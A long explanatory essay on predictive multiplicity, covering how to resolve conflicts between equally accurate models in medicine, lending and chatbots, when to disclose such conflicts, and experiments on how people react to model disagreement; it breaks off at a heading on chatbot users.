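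The rule also lets more people qualify for the lowest category as the developer adds models. If 2% of the models a developer could train would classify someone as low risk, the chance that at least one of them will is 18% with ten models and 87% with 100. The developer therefore has to fix the number and kinds of model in advance, or almost anybody could eventually qualify.

### What is most favourable to a patient

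A lower score nearly always benefits an inmate, but it is much less clear which score benefits a patient. Suppose the pills Ana's clinic offers would prevent a quarter of heart attacks, and Ana thinks the side effects of treating 100 people are as bad as 2.5 heart attacks. If her risk is 14%, treating 100 people like her prevents 3.5 heart attacks, so the pills are worth taking. If it is 6%, they prevent only 1.5 and do more harm than good. The clinic doesn't know which model is right, so it can't tell which answer is better for her.

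Offering treatment whenever at least one model recommends it would also change the advice for many other patients. Of the five patients whose predictions the clinic compared earlier, it would treat Dev and Ewa under a majority vote. If one model's recommendation were enough, it would also treat Ana and Chloe, although nine of the ten models recommend against treating Chloe.

The clinic can do better by asking Ana what she wants. If she doesn't mind the side effects much and would take the pills at a risk of 7% or more, nine of her ten models favour treatment. If she would take them only at a risk of at least 15%, none does. If she agrees with the clinic's threshold of 10%, the average estimate of 9.6% implies that treating 100 people like her would prevent 2.4 heart attacks and cause side effects she considers as bad as 2.5. On that estimate, the two choices are about equally good, so the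 clinic can reasonably leave the decision to her.

A high predicted risk hurts someone seeking parole but helps someone seeking a place on a support programme. Even a loan approval doesn't help a borrower who will default. Singh and Castillo limit their argument to punitive decisions, where an overestimate harms the person, which seems right.

### Drawing lots when there isn't enough for everyone

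An organisation can't follow the most generous rule when ten people need four beds. Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024) argue in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized* that organisations should often hold a lottery in such cases. They rely on the philosopher John Broome's idea that a person has a claim to a good when it is owed to them as a matter of fairness. Suppose two patients need one kidney, and the first would have a 51% chance of surviving with it and the second a 49% chance. Always giving it to the first patient ignores the second's claim, which is almost as strong. A lottery would give both patients a chance at the kidney, and Broome wants those chances to reflect the strength of their claims.

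Another philosopher, Brad Hooker, objected that a weighted lottery could let a very weak claim beat a very strong one. It would be terrible if a patient with a 1% chance of survival won the kidney over one with a 99% chance. In response, Jain and colleagues propose giving some of the goods to the people with the strongest claims and holding the lottery only among those near the cut-off.

Their second argument is that the predictions are uncertain, so an organisation that always picks the top scores treats tiny differences in score as real. Creel and Hellman's worry about people being shut out everywhere is also a reason to draw lots.

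When models conflict over who should get a scarce resource, Jain and colleagues propose training several models on resampled data. Anyone selected by all the models gets the resource. People selected by only some of the models enter a lottery for what is left, weighted by the share of models that selected them. If four of ten models selected Ana for a scarce treatment, she would enter with a weight of 0.4. Her chance of winning would depend on who else entered. If one treatment were left and her only rival had a weight of 0.8, her chance would be one in three.

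They tested this on Swiss records of unemployed people, imagining a programme with places for a quarter of them. They scored each method by the share of places that went to people who stayed unemployed for at least a year. Giving the places to the people with the highest predicted risk from a random forest scored 64.3%. Using 11 forests and allocating about a third of the places by lottery scored 64.1%. With decision trees, which disagreed more, nearly three-quarters of the places went by lottery and the score fell from 62.9% to 61.5%. Giving all the places out at random would have scored about 44%. In a separate simulation with more than two organisations, a 2% loss of this kind led to a drop of more than 20% in the share of people rejected by every organisation.

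So a lottery among borderline cases can have very little downside. But the share of models that select a person only roughly indicates the strength of that person's claim, because it depends on which models the developer trained. The organisation also has to draw once and keep to the result. If Ana could get a new draw at each visit, with a 0.4 chance each time, she would have a 78% chance of getting treatment within three visits.

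Jain and colleagues exclude criminal justice from their recommendation of lotteries, because a court should judge each defendant on the facts and not in competition with others. Their argument from scarcity also doesn't apply to Ana, as long as the clinic has enough pills for everybody.

### What people say they prefer

Meyer and colleagues asked 358 American adults, recruited online, how an organisation should decide when two equally good models conflict. Each person considered one of eight tasks, including tumour detection, tax audits and airline upgrades, and made eight choices between randomly paired options. The published results imply that people chose each option about this often when it was available:

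| When the models conflict | Chosen |
|---|---|
| Let a human expert decide | 80% |
| Train a more complex model | 61% |
| Give the outcome the person wants | 58% |
| Use the original model | 42% |
| Give the outcome the person doesn't want | 33% |
| Choose at random | 28% |

People disliked always using the same model, but they disliked choosing one at random much more. This is a little odd, because someone who uses the system only once can't predict the outcome either way. Perhaps they valued having a fixed model that someone could hold to account. They preferred a human expert, especially when the stakes were high.

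The survey is weaker evidence against the lottery that Jain and colleagues propose, a weighted draw among borderline candidates after the clearest cases have received their places. Respondents read about choosing an outcome at random, not about a draw of this kind. Meyer and colleagues first asked for suggestions without listing any options. Only ten people mentioned random choice, but five of them were among the 46 who had read about airline upgrades, where seats are limited.

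Human experts may also have been popular partly because the survey made consulting them so easy. It added at most something like a 15-minute longer wait or a $5 fee, and respondents didn't have to consider what happens when a third of all cases need review. Meyer and colleagues suggest using an ensemble to reduce the number of conflicts and sending only the remaining ones to a person. That seems a sensible compromise for decisions like Maya's loan, where the lender has time to look again at a few borderline applications.

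Learning about the conflict didn't significantly change how fair people thought the systems were overall. But people had clear views on how to resolve it, so an organisation that ignores the conflict or settles it by chance should expect to have to explain why.

### When the provider picks the model that suits it

A provider choosing among equally good models can pick the one that serves its own interests. Suppose an insurer has ten equally accurate models for reviewing claims, with approval rates ranging from 60% to 66%. If it deploys the strictest, it pays six fewer claims per 100 than it would with the most lenient, without lowering its reported accuracy.

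Cavus (2026), in *Trustworthy Calibration or Vulnerability*, describes soft manipulation, in which a provider chooses among defensible features, settings and calibration methods until it gets the results it wants, without tampering with the model. An auditor who tests the finished model, or even reads its code, will find a properly trained model that answers consistently, because the evidence is in the models that the provider trained and didn't use.

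The same problem affects every rule in this section. A provider could try averaging, voting and abstention on last year's cases and adopt whichever costs it least, or drop a few models from the ensemble to change the result of the vote. It should therefore write down the rule, the kinds of model it will use and the level of agreement it will require before it sees who would benefit. It should also keep the models it rejected, so an auditor can run them on the same people and check whether the model it chose is the most profitable.

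## Deciding whether to tell the person

Suppose Ana's clinic uses one of the models that put her heart risk at 9%, and her doctor says, "Your risk is 9%, so you don't need treatment." The company that supplied the model knows that ten equally good models put her risk between 6% and 14%, and that four of them would have recommended treatment, but nobody tells Ana.

### What "your risk is 9%" tells Ana

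A speaker who says something they believe to be false is lying. A speaker can also say something true that leaves the listener with a false belief, like a seller who says a car passed its last inspection but not that the inspection was four years ago. Or the speaker can simply leave something out, which is dishonest only if the listener could reasonably expect to hear it.

It's hard to call the doctor's figure false. Nobody knows the true rate of heart attacks among people like Ana, and if "your risk is 9%" means that the clinic's model gives 9%, then it's true. But if Ana asked whether other good models gave the same advice, anyone who knew they didn't would be lying if they said yes.

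The better complaint is that the statement is misleading. People tend to give an exact number when they have an exact measurement, so "9%" suggests that somebody can tell a 9% risk from an 11% one. And "so you don't need treatment" suggests that the evidence is conclusive, when only six of the ten models support that advice. The second suggestion is more serious because Ana will act on it.

The doctor could reply that every estimate is uncertain and that adults know this. People who hear there's a 30% chance of rain don't think the forecaster has ruled out 35%. If Ana already treats the 9% as rough, she hasn't formed a false belief from it.

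This seems right about ordinary uncertainty, but not about a conflict that is unusually large for one patient. Boris, another of the clinic's patients, is also given a single number and advised not to take pills. He and Ana will presumably make the same allowance for error, even though all ten models agree about him, while her advice depends on which model is used. The supplier can tell the two cases apart but the patients can't, so it shouldn't rely on their general caution.

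Ana's doctor probably can't tell them apart either. Riley and colleagues point out that most clinical models give users only a single figure. For example, the brain-injury calculator IMPACT shows no interval around its estimate, though CRASH does. A doctor who passes on the 9% in good faith isn't deceiving anyone. The supplier is the one leaving something out, and it should at least show the conflict to the clinic.

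A supplier that has never trained a second model has no conflict to report. If honesty were its only duty, it could avoid telling people about conflicts by not checking for them. So suppliers should also have a duty to check, at least where the stakes are as high as they are in medicine.

### What honesty requires of a chatbot

Omar's chatbot told him to see a doctor today in 14 of 20 runs and to wait in the other six. If it tells him flatly that he can wait, it will probably say the opposite on the next run. We would expect a person whose advice changed that often to admit they were unsure. It's less clear that a language model has a belief it could misreport, and in a single conversation it has no record of the other answers it might have given. But the company behind it can ask the question 20 times, so it makes more sense to hold the company responsible for how confident the chatbot sounds.

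Researchers can measure the mismatch. In *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024) compare how decisively a model makes a claim with how often its own repeated answers contradict it. For a single claim, the score is:

faithfulness = 1 − |decisiveness − confidence|

Decisiveness is how likely a reader would think the claim is, judging only by the wording. Confidence is the share of the model's repeated answers that don't contradict the claim. For Omar's question, the scores might look like this:

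| Answer | Decisiveness | Confidence | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "See a doctor today." | 1 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| "You can wait." | 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| "You should probably see a doctor today." | 0.7 | 0.7 | 1 |
| "You might be able to wait, but I doubt it." | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1 |

Yona and colleagues found that the models of the time usually answered factual questions decisively, even when their answers varied. When prompted to express uncertainty, the models hedged, but how much they hedged was a poor guide to how much their answers varied. Those models are now old, and short factual questions are easier to score than medical advice, so the result gives companies more reason to run this test on today's chatbots than to expect them to fail it.

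A good score is also a fairly weak requirement, because the measure compares the wording with the model's other answers and not with the truth. GPT-5.2 gave the same wrong triage advice in every run for some scenarios, and it would have scored a perfect 1 if it had stated that advice without hedging. Training a model to vary its answers less could also raise its score, even if the doubt remained.

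### What a patient needs to know before agreeing

A clinic could avoid misleading Ana by telling her almost nothing, but then she couldn't make an informed choice about the pills. Informed consent requires a doctor to tell the patient what is material to the decision. One common definition of "material" is whatever a reasonable patient would consider significant.

Cohen (2020), in *Informed Consent and Medical Artificial Intelligence*, explains that about half of American states require doctors to disclose what a reasonable doctor would, while the rest require them to disclose what a reasonable patient would want to know. A leading case for the patient-based standard is *Canterbury v. Spence* (1972), in which a surgeon hadn't told a young man that an operation for back pain could paralyse him. The court held that the patient's need for information, rather than medical custom, determines what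 the doctor must say. Some states require informed consent only for surgery and other invasive procedures, which would exclude Ana's pills.

Cohen concludes that existing American law usually doesn't require doctors to tell patients that they used AI. A doctor's recommendation may draw on half-remembered lectures, recent journal articles and the last 30 patients the doctor saw. Nobody expects the doctor to list all of these, and a model's output seems like one more source.

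He also considers other comparisons. In one case, a patient said he had asked for a particular surgeon, but two of that surgeon's colleagues operated on him instead. In another, a doctor didn't tell a patient that he planned to develop a cell line from the patient's spleen. AI is more like the substitute surgeons when the doctor adopts its recommendation automatically, and more like the doctor's undisclosed interest in the cell line when a hospital has bought it to save money.

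A patient would surely want to know if the doctor had consulted a Magic 8-Ball, the toy that gives random answers. Cohen thinks the problem is that the doctor has no "epistemic warrant", or good reason to believe the toy works. A doctor can have such a warrant for an AI model without understanding the model, for example because a regulator has reviewed it, just as doctors can recommend aspirin without being able to explain how it works.

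Cohen finds the legal case for disclosure more plausible when:

- the patient asks how the doctor reached the recommendation, and the doctor gives a misleading answer;
- the AI has a central role in the decision;
- the AI serves some aim that may conflict with the patient's interests, such as cutting costs;
- the doctor lacks a good reason to believe that the AI's recommendations are sound.

Even then, a patient would struggle to win a lawsuit. Ana would have to suffer the harm she wasn't warned about, presumably a heart attack, and convince a court that she would have taken the pills if she had known about the conflicting advice.

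Cohen writes about the use of AI in general, but his idea of a warrant can also apply to a single recommendation. The clinic may have an excellent reason to trust its model for most patients. In Ana's case, though, it has an equally good reason to trust nine other models, four of which recommend treatment. So the clinic has a strong warrant for using the model but a weak one for telling Ana that she doesn't need treatment.

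Courts applying the patient's standard mostly look for information about the risks and benefits of a treatment and its alternatives. This includes the fact that the decision about the pills is close, which would be just as relevant if the doctor had worked out the risk by hand.

Cohen discusses Howard Brody's more demanding proposal that doctors reason aloud in language the patient understands. A doctor following it who knew that the models disagreed would have to say so. But Cohen notes that most doctors don't meet this standard even in ordinary cases. Cohen also imagines doctors and patients changing a model's inputs together to see how easily the recommendation changes. His example is the care of very premature babies, where doctors already use online calculators to estimate survival. Comparing several models could also show how easily a recommendation changes, though few doctors would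 have time to do it for every prescription.

### Whether Hatherley's objections cover a known conflict

Hatherley (2024), in *Are clinicians ethically obligated to disclose their use of medical machine learning*, argues that doctors do nothing wrong by not mentioning that they used AI. He limits this claim to systems that support a doctor's decision and don't keep learning after approval. He answers four arguments for a duty to disclose:

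| Argument for disclosure | Hatherley's reply |
|---|---|
| Risk: these systems can be biased, perform badly in a new hospital or be open to cyberattacks | Some of the dangers are exaggerated. Hospitals should fix the serious ones, limit the system's role or not use it. Doctors don't disclose their own biases either |
| Rights: patients have a right to refuse diagnosis by AI, so they need to know about it | A right this broad would let patients refuse any practice they had reasonable worries about, and hospitals would have to maintain AI-free alternatives |
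| Materiality: many patients would decide differently if they knew | Patients' preferences can't settle what doctors owe them. In a homophobic society, many might want to know whether the doctor was gay. A reasonable patient also wouldn't share the irrational distrust of algorithms |
| Autonomy: systems contain value judgments, such as putting a longer life before a better one, and doctors may be unable to explain their outputs | Textbooks contain value judgments too, and the doctor still discusses the options with the patient. Mentioning an opaque system doesn't make it any easier to explain |

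These replies are fairly convincing about the mere fact that a doctor used AI, but less so if the doctor also knows that equally good models disagree about the patient's treatment.

The reply about materiality is the weakest. Ana would want to know about the split because it bears on whether to take the pills, not because she distrusts computers. Suppose her doctor had consulted two equally respected textbooks, and one recommended treatment for a patient like her while the other didn't. The doctor wouldn't need to name the books, but it would be wrong to present one book's advice as settled.

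On risk, Hatherley replies that hospitals should fix faults instead of disclosing them. That is right when more data would resolve the conflict. A model that disagrees with equally good models on half of its patients probably shouldn't be in use at all. But Ana's clinic had already tried reconciliation, and if it stopped using the model, her doctor would have to guess.

Doctors rarely tell patients that a colleague might have given different advice, so he could also object that telling Ana about the models' disagreement is a double standard. But a doctor usually doesn't know what nine colleagues would have said about this patient. If the doctor had asked them and four had recommended treatment, Ana would expect to hear about it, so treating models and colleagues alike supports telling her.

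His reply about rights still holds, but telling Ana that the decision is close doesn't give her a right to AI-free care. His reply about autonomy depends on the doctor discussing the options properly, which a doctor probably can't do while hiding that the models disagree. Disclosure would also help here, because Ana can settle a close decision by how she feels about taking daily pills, whereas she can't do much with the news that a model is opaque.

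A doctor can tell Ana that the decision is close without mentioning AI. A doctor can also tell her that AI helped produce the estimate but leave out the conflict. This would satisfy a duty to disclose AI use but would not help her decide.

Koliou, Kourtidis and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models in Surgical Shared Decision-Making*, would have doctors disclose more than Hatherley would. They think disclosure should depend on what the AI does. Doctors may not need to tell each patient that AI corrected the grammar of a leaflet, but they do need to tell a patient when it has estimated that patient's own risk. One of their criteria is whether the output changes the recommendation, and Ana's conflict matters for the same reason. Their proposal rests on a literature review and agreement among themselves, and nobody has yet tested it in practice.

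### Grounds for demanding a review

Maya needs the information for a different reason. Her lender has already refused her, and if she knew that four of ten equally good models would have approved her, she could use that to challenge the decision.

*Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) distinguishes contesting a decision from seeking recourse. A loan applicant who seeks recourse accepts the refusal and asks what would get the loan approved, such as paying off a credit card, while one who contests the refusal argues that it was wrong. The paper shows that common kinds of explanation, such as "you would have got the loan with a higher income", are weak grounds for contesting. Even if such an explanation conflicts with a sound intuition about lending, it shows only that the model makes a mistake on some case close to the applicant's,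 not necessarily on the applicant's own.

They argue that a conflict between models is better evidence, and they prove a lower bound on the chance of error. Given Maya's recorded details and the risk the lender is willing to take, either approval or refusal is the correct decision. If refusal is correct, four of the ten models are wrong about her. If approval is correct, six are wrong. So a model picked at random is wrong about her at least 40% of the time:

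chance that a randomly chosen model is wrong about x ≥ c(x)

Here c(x) is the conflict ratio. The proof assumes that Maya's details are correct, and the argument also requires that the lender has no good reason to think its model is better than the others.

This result applies to a model chosen before anybody has seen its answer, so it doesn't mean that the refusal Maya received has at least a 40% chance of being wrong. If refusal is the correct decision, all six models that refuse her are right. The bound shows that the lender's way of choosing a model is unreliable for people like Maya, but it doesn't show which answer is wrong.

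Freiesleben and colleagues treat such conflicts as evidence that can justify reversing a decision. That seems too strong for a six-to-four split, since the lender would then be siding with the minority.

Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, draw a distinction that fits Maya's case better. They separate evidence strong enough to overturn a decision from evidence strong enough only to trigger a review. To contest a decision, they require only the second kind, which shows a serious possibility of error. They also say that knowing how uncertain a model is about a particular decision can help the person's case, even though it doesn't explain how the model reached its answer.

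By that standard, Maya should get a review because the models disagree about her. Someone who challenges a model that is 95% accurate has to argue that their case is among the 5% it gets wrong. Disagreement between models can be evidence of that, as it was in the Adult income data.

The reviewer will usually need information the models didn't have. Freiesleben and colleagues propose letting people check the recorded facts about them and submit new evidence. Maya, for example, could send pay slips from a new job.

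But people don't always know which facts would help. Huang and Grote imagine a vegan called Yaojun, for whom a model predicts chronic fatigue, presumably because vegans often get too little iron. He has thalassaemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave patients with too much iron, so the pattern doesn't apply to him. To point this out, he would have to know how diet, iron and fatigue are connected. Huang and Grote suggest giving people in his position a case worker who knows the subject and the model.

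The lender also has a reason to report as little conflict as possible, so it could compare its model only with near-copies. An applicant could just as easily search for an unusual model that approves them. Freiesleben and colleagues would prevent both by drawing the comparison models at random from plausible, well-performing ones, without looking at the applicant's details.

They accept that training several models to the same standards of fairness and accountability would cost money. They answer that a right to contest a decision is of little use without evidence, and that a decision-maker who can't provide any should perhaps not automate the decision. This is reasonable for a large lender. A small clinic that buys its model would have to rely on the supplier, which could do the work once for all its customers.

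### What disclosure can cost

Riley and colleagues want every clinical model to indicate how uncertain its predictions are, but they don't want doctors to pass this on to every patient by default. The information is also meant for others, including hospitals and regulators. They describe a model built from only 500 heart attack patients, which estimated one person's risk of dying within 30 days at 24%, with a 95% interval from about 8% to 58%. A hospital that sees an interval that wide can look for a better model instead of leaving patients to interpret it.

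One reason not to tell the person is that the extra information could overload them. A single risk is already hard to understand, and a range around it adds a second kind of uncertainty. Cohen similarly argues that if doctors use consent forms to disclose everything that might conceivably matter, patients can't tell the serious risks from the trivial ones.

Disclosure can also worry people. Riley and colleagues cite an international group on patient decision aids, which advises caution because uncertainty may be "psychologically aversive and difficult to understand". But the patient groups Riley's team consulted generally wanted to know how uncertain their own predictions were. A member of a group for Ewing sarcoma, a type of cancer, recalled a consultant giving a "70% chance of survival" and wondered how reliable that was. This person said that knowing the uncertainty might have changed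 the treatment, and that telling patients predictions are uncertain is "ethically mandatory". They accepted that some patients won't want the information, perhaps because they have only one treatment available. People who volunteer to advise researchers may want more information than most patients, so these views don't show what Ana would prefer.

A clinic could first ask Ana whether she wants to know. Cohen doubts this works, because people can't tell whether they want information until they know what it is. He compares it to hearing that a lot of people were talking about you yesterday and being asked whether you want to know what they said. The clinic can partly avoid this problem by describing the kind of information it has. Ana can probably say whether she would want to be told when a decision is close, before she learns that this one is.

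Patients might also lose trust in good advice. If following a model's advice improves people's health on average, a disclosure that leads them to ignore it could do harm. Boris would lose out by ignoring his advice, because all ten models support it. But Ana could reasonably become less confident in her advice, since it isn't clearly sound. Riley and colleagues add that patients may trust a prediction more if the doctor can tell them it is precise, so a clinic that checks for conflict may also be able to reassure people like Boris.

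The most serious worry is that disclosure could shift the burden onto the patient. Hatherley fears that hospitals and developers would use it to avoid blame for systems they should have fixed or never used. In *Disclosure as Absolution in Medicine*, Spector-Bagdady and London (2025) explain that this is tempting because consent can make permissible something that would otherwise be wrong, such as cutting a person open. But they argue that consent can't make up for poor evidence that a tool works, because patients can't judge or repair its faults. Often patients can't even decline the tool. For example, some hospitals' record systems automatically warn staff that a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and usually neither the patient nor the doctor can opt out.

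Chatbots make it easy to shift the burden this way. A disclaimer under every answer that the chatbot can make mistakes doesn't help Omar judge whether this answer is unreliable, but it lets the company say it warned him. A company that finds its chatbot gives conflicting answers to questions like his should try to fix the problem, and tell users only about the doubt that remains.

### A graded test

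Before deciding what to tell a patient, a clinic can ask whether the models' results fall on opposite sides of a decision threshold, how far apart they are, and whether the patient can act on the information.

The threshold should be the patient's own where possible. Riley and colleagues imagine a model that estimates a man's risk of prostate cancer at 0.5%, with an interval from 0.1% to 10%. An 85-year-old with several other illnesses might decide against a biopsy anywhere in that range. A healthy 40-year-old might worry about the 10% and ask for more tests. In the same way, if Ana's own threshold were above all ten estimates, the clinic could leave the conflict out. Her doctor therefore has to ask what she wants before deciding how much to say. (Some patients also use a risk to plan their work or family life, and then a wide range can matter even if it doesn't affect treatment.)

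Riley and colleagues suggest measuring the size of the conflict by calculating how much of a patient's uncertainty distribution falls on each side of the threshold. They give a 60–40 split as an example of a result that might be too inconclusive to act on without more information. Ana's models also split 60–40, but Riley and colleagues are describing one model's uncertainty, not a vote among several models. Their figure is only an example, so the clinic would have to choose its own limit, and should probably accept less conflict when a mistake could be fatal.

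The size of the gap between the predictions also matters. If half of the models gave Ana a risk of 9.9% and the other half 10.1%, the conflict ratio would be at its maximum, but she would only need to know that her risk is about 10%, the threshold at which the clinic offers treatment.

Ana can act on the information by taking the pills, asking for another test or coming back in a year. An unconscious patient can't do anything about conflicting sepsis warnings, so the hospital has to deal with them. But a lender that has no process for reviewing refusals shouldn't be able to use that as a reason to stay silent. It should create one, because a loan is an important decision.

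Applied to the people in these examples, and leaving aside any notice that the law requires, the test might give these results:

| Person | Conflict | What to tell them |
|---|---|---|
| Boris | None of ten models recommends treatment | The estimate and the advice |
| Chloe | One of ten recommends treatment | The estimate and the advice, and the conflict if she asks |
| Ana | Four of ten recommend treatment | That the decision is close and can depend on what she prefers, even if she doesn't ask |
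| Maya | Four of ten would approve the loan | That equally good models were split, and how to get a review |
| Omar | Six of 20 answers say "wait" | That the advice is uncertain, and whom he can call to settle it |

Chloe's case is the hardest to grade. One model's disagreement is weak evidence, but a fatal illness might justify telling her about it anyway. If she asks whether all the models agreed, the clinic has to say that one didn't.

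## Wording the disclosure and testing its effect

Ana's doctor could tell her in one sentence that the decision about the pills is close, or could give her a page of detail. A disclosure of conflicting predictions can contain up to five things:

- the range of the predictions, which for Ana is 6% to 14%
- the number of models on each side, which is four for treatment and six against
- the reason the models differ
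- what would settle the question, if anything would
- what the person should do in the meantime

Software can fill in the range and the count for every patient, but someone who knows the models and what the clinic can offer has to fill in the other items. The disclosure must also give the real reason the models disagree. If they differ because only some of them use Ana's kidney test, the clinic should use those models instead of telling her about a conflict.

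### Four versions for Ana

| Version | Wording |
|---|---|
| Bare range | "Your risk of a heart attack in the next ten years is between 6% and 14%." |
| Range and count | "We used ten equally good computer models. They put your ten-year risk of a heart attack between 6% and 14%. Four of them recommend pills and six don't." |
| With the reason | "This is a close decision. Out of 100 people like you, we'd expect somewhere between 6 and 14 to have a heart attack in the next ten years, and we usually offer pills from 10. We can't be more exact, because equally good computer models give different answers and nothing in your records shows which one to believe." |
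| With a next step | The same, followed by: "The pills prevent about one in four of these heart attacks, but you'd take one every day and might get side effects. How you feel about that can settle it. Another test might also give a clearer answer. You don't have to decide today. If you'd rather wait, we'll check again in a year, and you can change your mind before then." |

If Ana sees only the range, she learns that nobody knows her risk exactly, but not that treatment starts at 10%, so she can't see that the advice could have gone the other way. She may also assume that her true risk must lie between the two numbers, even though training more models could have widened the range.

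Adding the count shows her that the advice depends on the model. But she could easily take "six don't" to mean a 60% chance that she doesn't need the pills, or imagine ten doctors voting, though models trained on the same patients are much less independent than doctors. If the clinic doesn't explain why the models disagree, she may also conclude that it doesn't know what it's doing.

A patient who is told the reason can understand that the decision is close and why the clinic doesn't just use the best model. But she still can't do anything with this information except worry or ask the doctor to choose.

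The version with a next step gives her a way to decide, but it is long, and a patient who finds numbers hard may lose track of it. That's why it starts with "this is a close decision", which the doctor could say aloud before handing over the rest on paper. Riley and colleagues think any such message has to be tailored to the person and the setting, so a clinic should treat this wording as a draft to adapt.

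Maya's message could leave out the range. Omar may be ill now, so his message should focus on what to do next, including which symptoms mean he shouldn't wait.

### How people react to different wordings

People may react differently to "between 6% and 14%" and "our models disagree", even when both describe the same predictions. *Conflictive Uncertainty* compares reactions to ambiguous and conflicting information about a medicine. On a scale from 0 to 100, people's average certainty that the medicine worked was 45 when the information was ambiguous and 33 when it conflicted. The sources' credibility also fell, from 49 to 38. People found doctors more credible, but conflict lowered their credibility by about as much, from 62 to 51.

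This suggests that the bare range would unsettle Ana least, but that isn't necessarily a reason to use it. If she would otherwise be too sure of a single figure, the disclosure is meant to make her less certain. The loss of credibility is a bigger worry, because she might start doubting sound advice from the clinic.

Showing a range can also increase trust. In *Missing Pieces*, Chen, Sadeh and colleagues (2024) gave 51 gig drivers a tool that recommended when to work and estimated what they would earn. Drivers trusted the tool more when it showed low and high estimates as well as the average. The researchers had expected them to trust it less, because its errors would be more visible.

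Some of the drivers who saw ranges also read what "a driver following this schedule will earn" on average, instead of what "you will earn". This hedged wording made drivers more willing to rely on the tool even when they didn't trust it much. "People like you" is a similar hedge, so a clinic should check whether it helps Ana understand her risk or only makes her more willing to follow advice. The drivers could also compare the estimates with their actual earnings, which Ana can't do with a ten-year risk.

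Some effects of a disclosure appear only when the advice changes. Mendoza and D'Agostino McGowan (2022), in *Randomized controlled trial*, showed 596 people an initial public health statement, with or without its uncertainty, and later gave them different advice. Among people who were less inclined to agree with the new advice, those who had seen the uncertainty had 1.61 times the odds of agreeing more with it (95% interval 1.15 to 2.25). Among people already inclined to agree, those who had seen the uncertainty had 0.54 times the odds, though the interval (0.27 to 1.03) just includes no effect. If Ana's clinic revises its advice next year, an earlier disclosure might make the change easier or harder for her to accept, depending on whether she was already inclined to agree with the new advice.

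### What people do when they see a conflict

Researchers who study AI advice call following wrong advice over-reliance and rejecting correct advice under-reliance. An ideal disclosure would reduce both. In most of the earlier experiments, people who saw a disagreement followed the AI less, whether or not it was right.

Reingold, Shen and Talati (2023), in *Dissenting Explanations*, asked 178 people to identify fake hotel reviews. Everyone saw a model's prediction for the same 20 reviews, and the model was wrong about eight of them. One group also saw the words that had led the model to its prediction. Another group saw those words and then a line saying that a second model predicted the opposite, with the words that supported that prediction.

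The people who saw the dissenting explanation followed the model's wrong predictions significantly less often than those who saw only the supporting one. They also reported the lowest trust of any group. Having more to read doesn't seem to explain the lower over-reliance, because a group that saw words for and against from a single model over-relied significantly more.

However, their accuracy didn't change significantly. If they had rejected more of the wrong predictions and kept following the right ones, it should have gone up, so they probably rejected more of the right ones too. Their answers matched the model's about as often as those of people who had judged the reviews without any AI, so the dissenting explanation seems to have mostly cancelled the model's influence. The two models disagreed on all 20 reviews, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when the models agree on some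 reviews and disagree on others.

Lu, Wang and Yin (2024), in *Does More Advice Help?*, measured under-reliance directly. They asked people whether film reviews were positive or negative, with help from a model that classified 15 of 20 correctly. In the first experiment, with 428 people, some participants also saw another person's answer. Over-reliance fell, under-reliance rose, and accuracy didn't change significantly. In the second, with 516 people, attributing the second opinion to another AI model instead of a person made little difference. Accuracy fell significantly in two of the four groups that saw second opinions.

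The second opinions were less accurate than the model's advice. Some came from people who agreed with the model only 30% of the time and who can't have been right about more than 55% of the reviews. Few participants can have read the reviews properly, because the 20 reviews came to roughly 5,800 words and the median participant finished the first experiment in under three minutes. The results may apply less to a patient making an important decision than to people who are skimming.

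In a third experiment with 336 people, some participants could request a second opinion. Overall, the results were much the same. But people who asked at least once, and whose second opinions usually agreed with the model, showed less over-reliance without more under-reliance. That is encouraging, though people who ask for a second opinion may be more careful to begin with.

### Three models, five models and a near-even split

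The experiment in *More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026) comes closest to Ana's situation, because its models were equally accurate. Tsuchiya and Baba recruited 348 people and showed 260 of them advice from one, three or five decision trees, each of which was right about 35 of the 50 test cases. Participants predicted a person's income, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether someone on a speed date would want to meet their partner again. They answered alone, saw each tree's prediction with a short explanation, and then answered again.

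Seeing three trees instead of one raised accuracy from 70.6% to 73.7% on the income task, and from a median of 64% to 68% on the dating task. It made no significant difference on the reoffending task. Five trees were not significantly better than one on any task.

Some of the gain from three trees may have come from better advice rather than from seeing the disagreement. If the trees' errors were unrelated, a majority of three would be right 78% of the time, compared with 70% for a single tree. No group saw only the majority's answer, so the experiment can't separate the two effects.

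It does show how strongly unanimity persuades people. On the income task, when participants had answered correctly and all three trees were wrong, they kept their own answer only 21% of the time, compared with 60% when two of the three were wrong. But disagreement among the trees also made people less likely to accept a correct majority. They did so 46% of the time, compared with 90% when all three trees were correct.

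When five trees split three to two, the same proportion as Ana's six to four, the advice didn't significantly improve accuracy on any task. On the income and reoffending tasks, people also became less confident. Tsuchiya and Baba attribute this to confusion. Another possible reason is that the trees had little useful advice to give in such cases. If so, losing confidence was sensible. Ana would also have been right to lose confidence, because she needs to know that the models can't decide for her.

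### When agreement persuades and conflict goes unused

People in the most recent experiment ignored disagreement but responded to agreement. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people with some experience of buying used cars whether 16 asking prices were reasonable. An AI system gave an overall answer based on photographs and technical specifications. Half of the participants also saw its separate answers based on the photographs alone and the specifications alone.

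| | Overall answer only | Separate answers shown too |
|---|---|---|
| Separate answers agree: followed correct advice | 70.8% | 80.0% |
| Separate answers agree: rejected wrong advice | 37.5% | 25.0% |
| Separate answers conflict: followed correct advice | 68.8% | 69.4% |
| Separate answers conflict: rejected wrong advice | 46.2% | 46.7% |

People who could see the agreement followed the advice more often, whether it was right or wrong. Seeing the conflict had almost no effect. Mishra and colleagues had chosen the cars so that the overall answer was right 75% of the time whether there was agreement or conflict. Agreement therefore wasn't evidence that the advice was correct, and people were wrong to be reassured by it.

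By the same logic, they were right to ignore the conflict, since it wasn't a sign of error. The experiment therefore doesn't show that people would miss a conflict that was a sign of error. The AI was also a single model answering separately about each kind of data, unlike Ana's ten models. But the experiment gives the clinic a good reason not to tell Boris "all ten models agree" unless past cases show that agreement makes the advice more reliable.

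### Chatbot users

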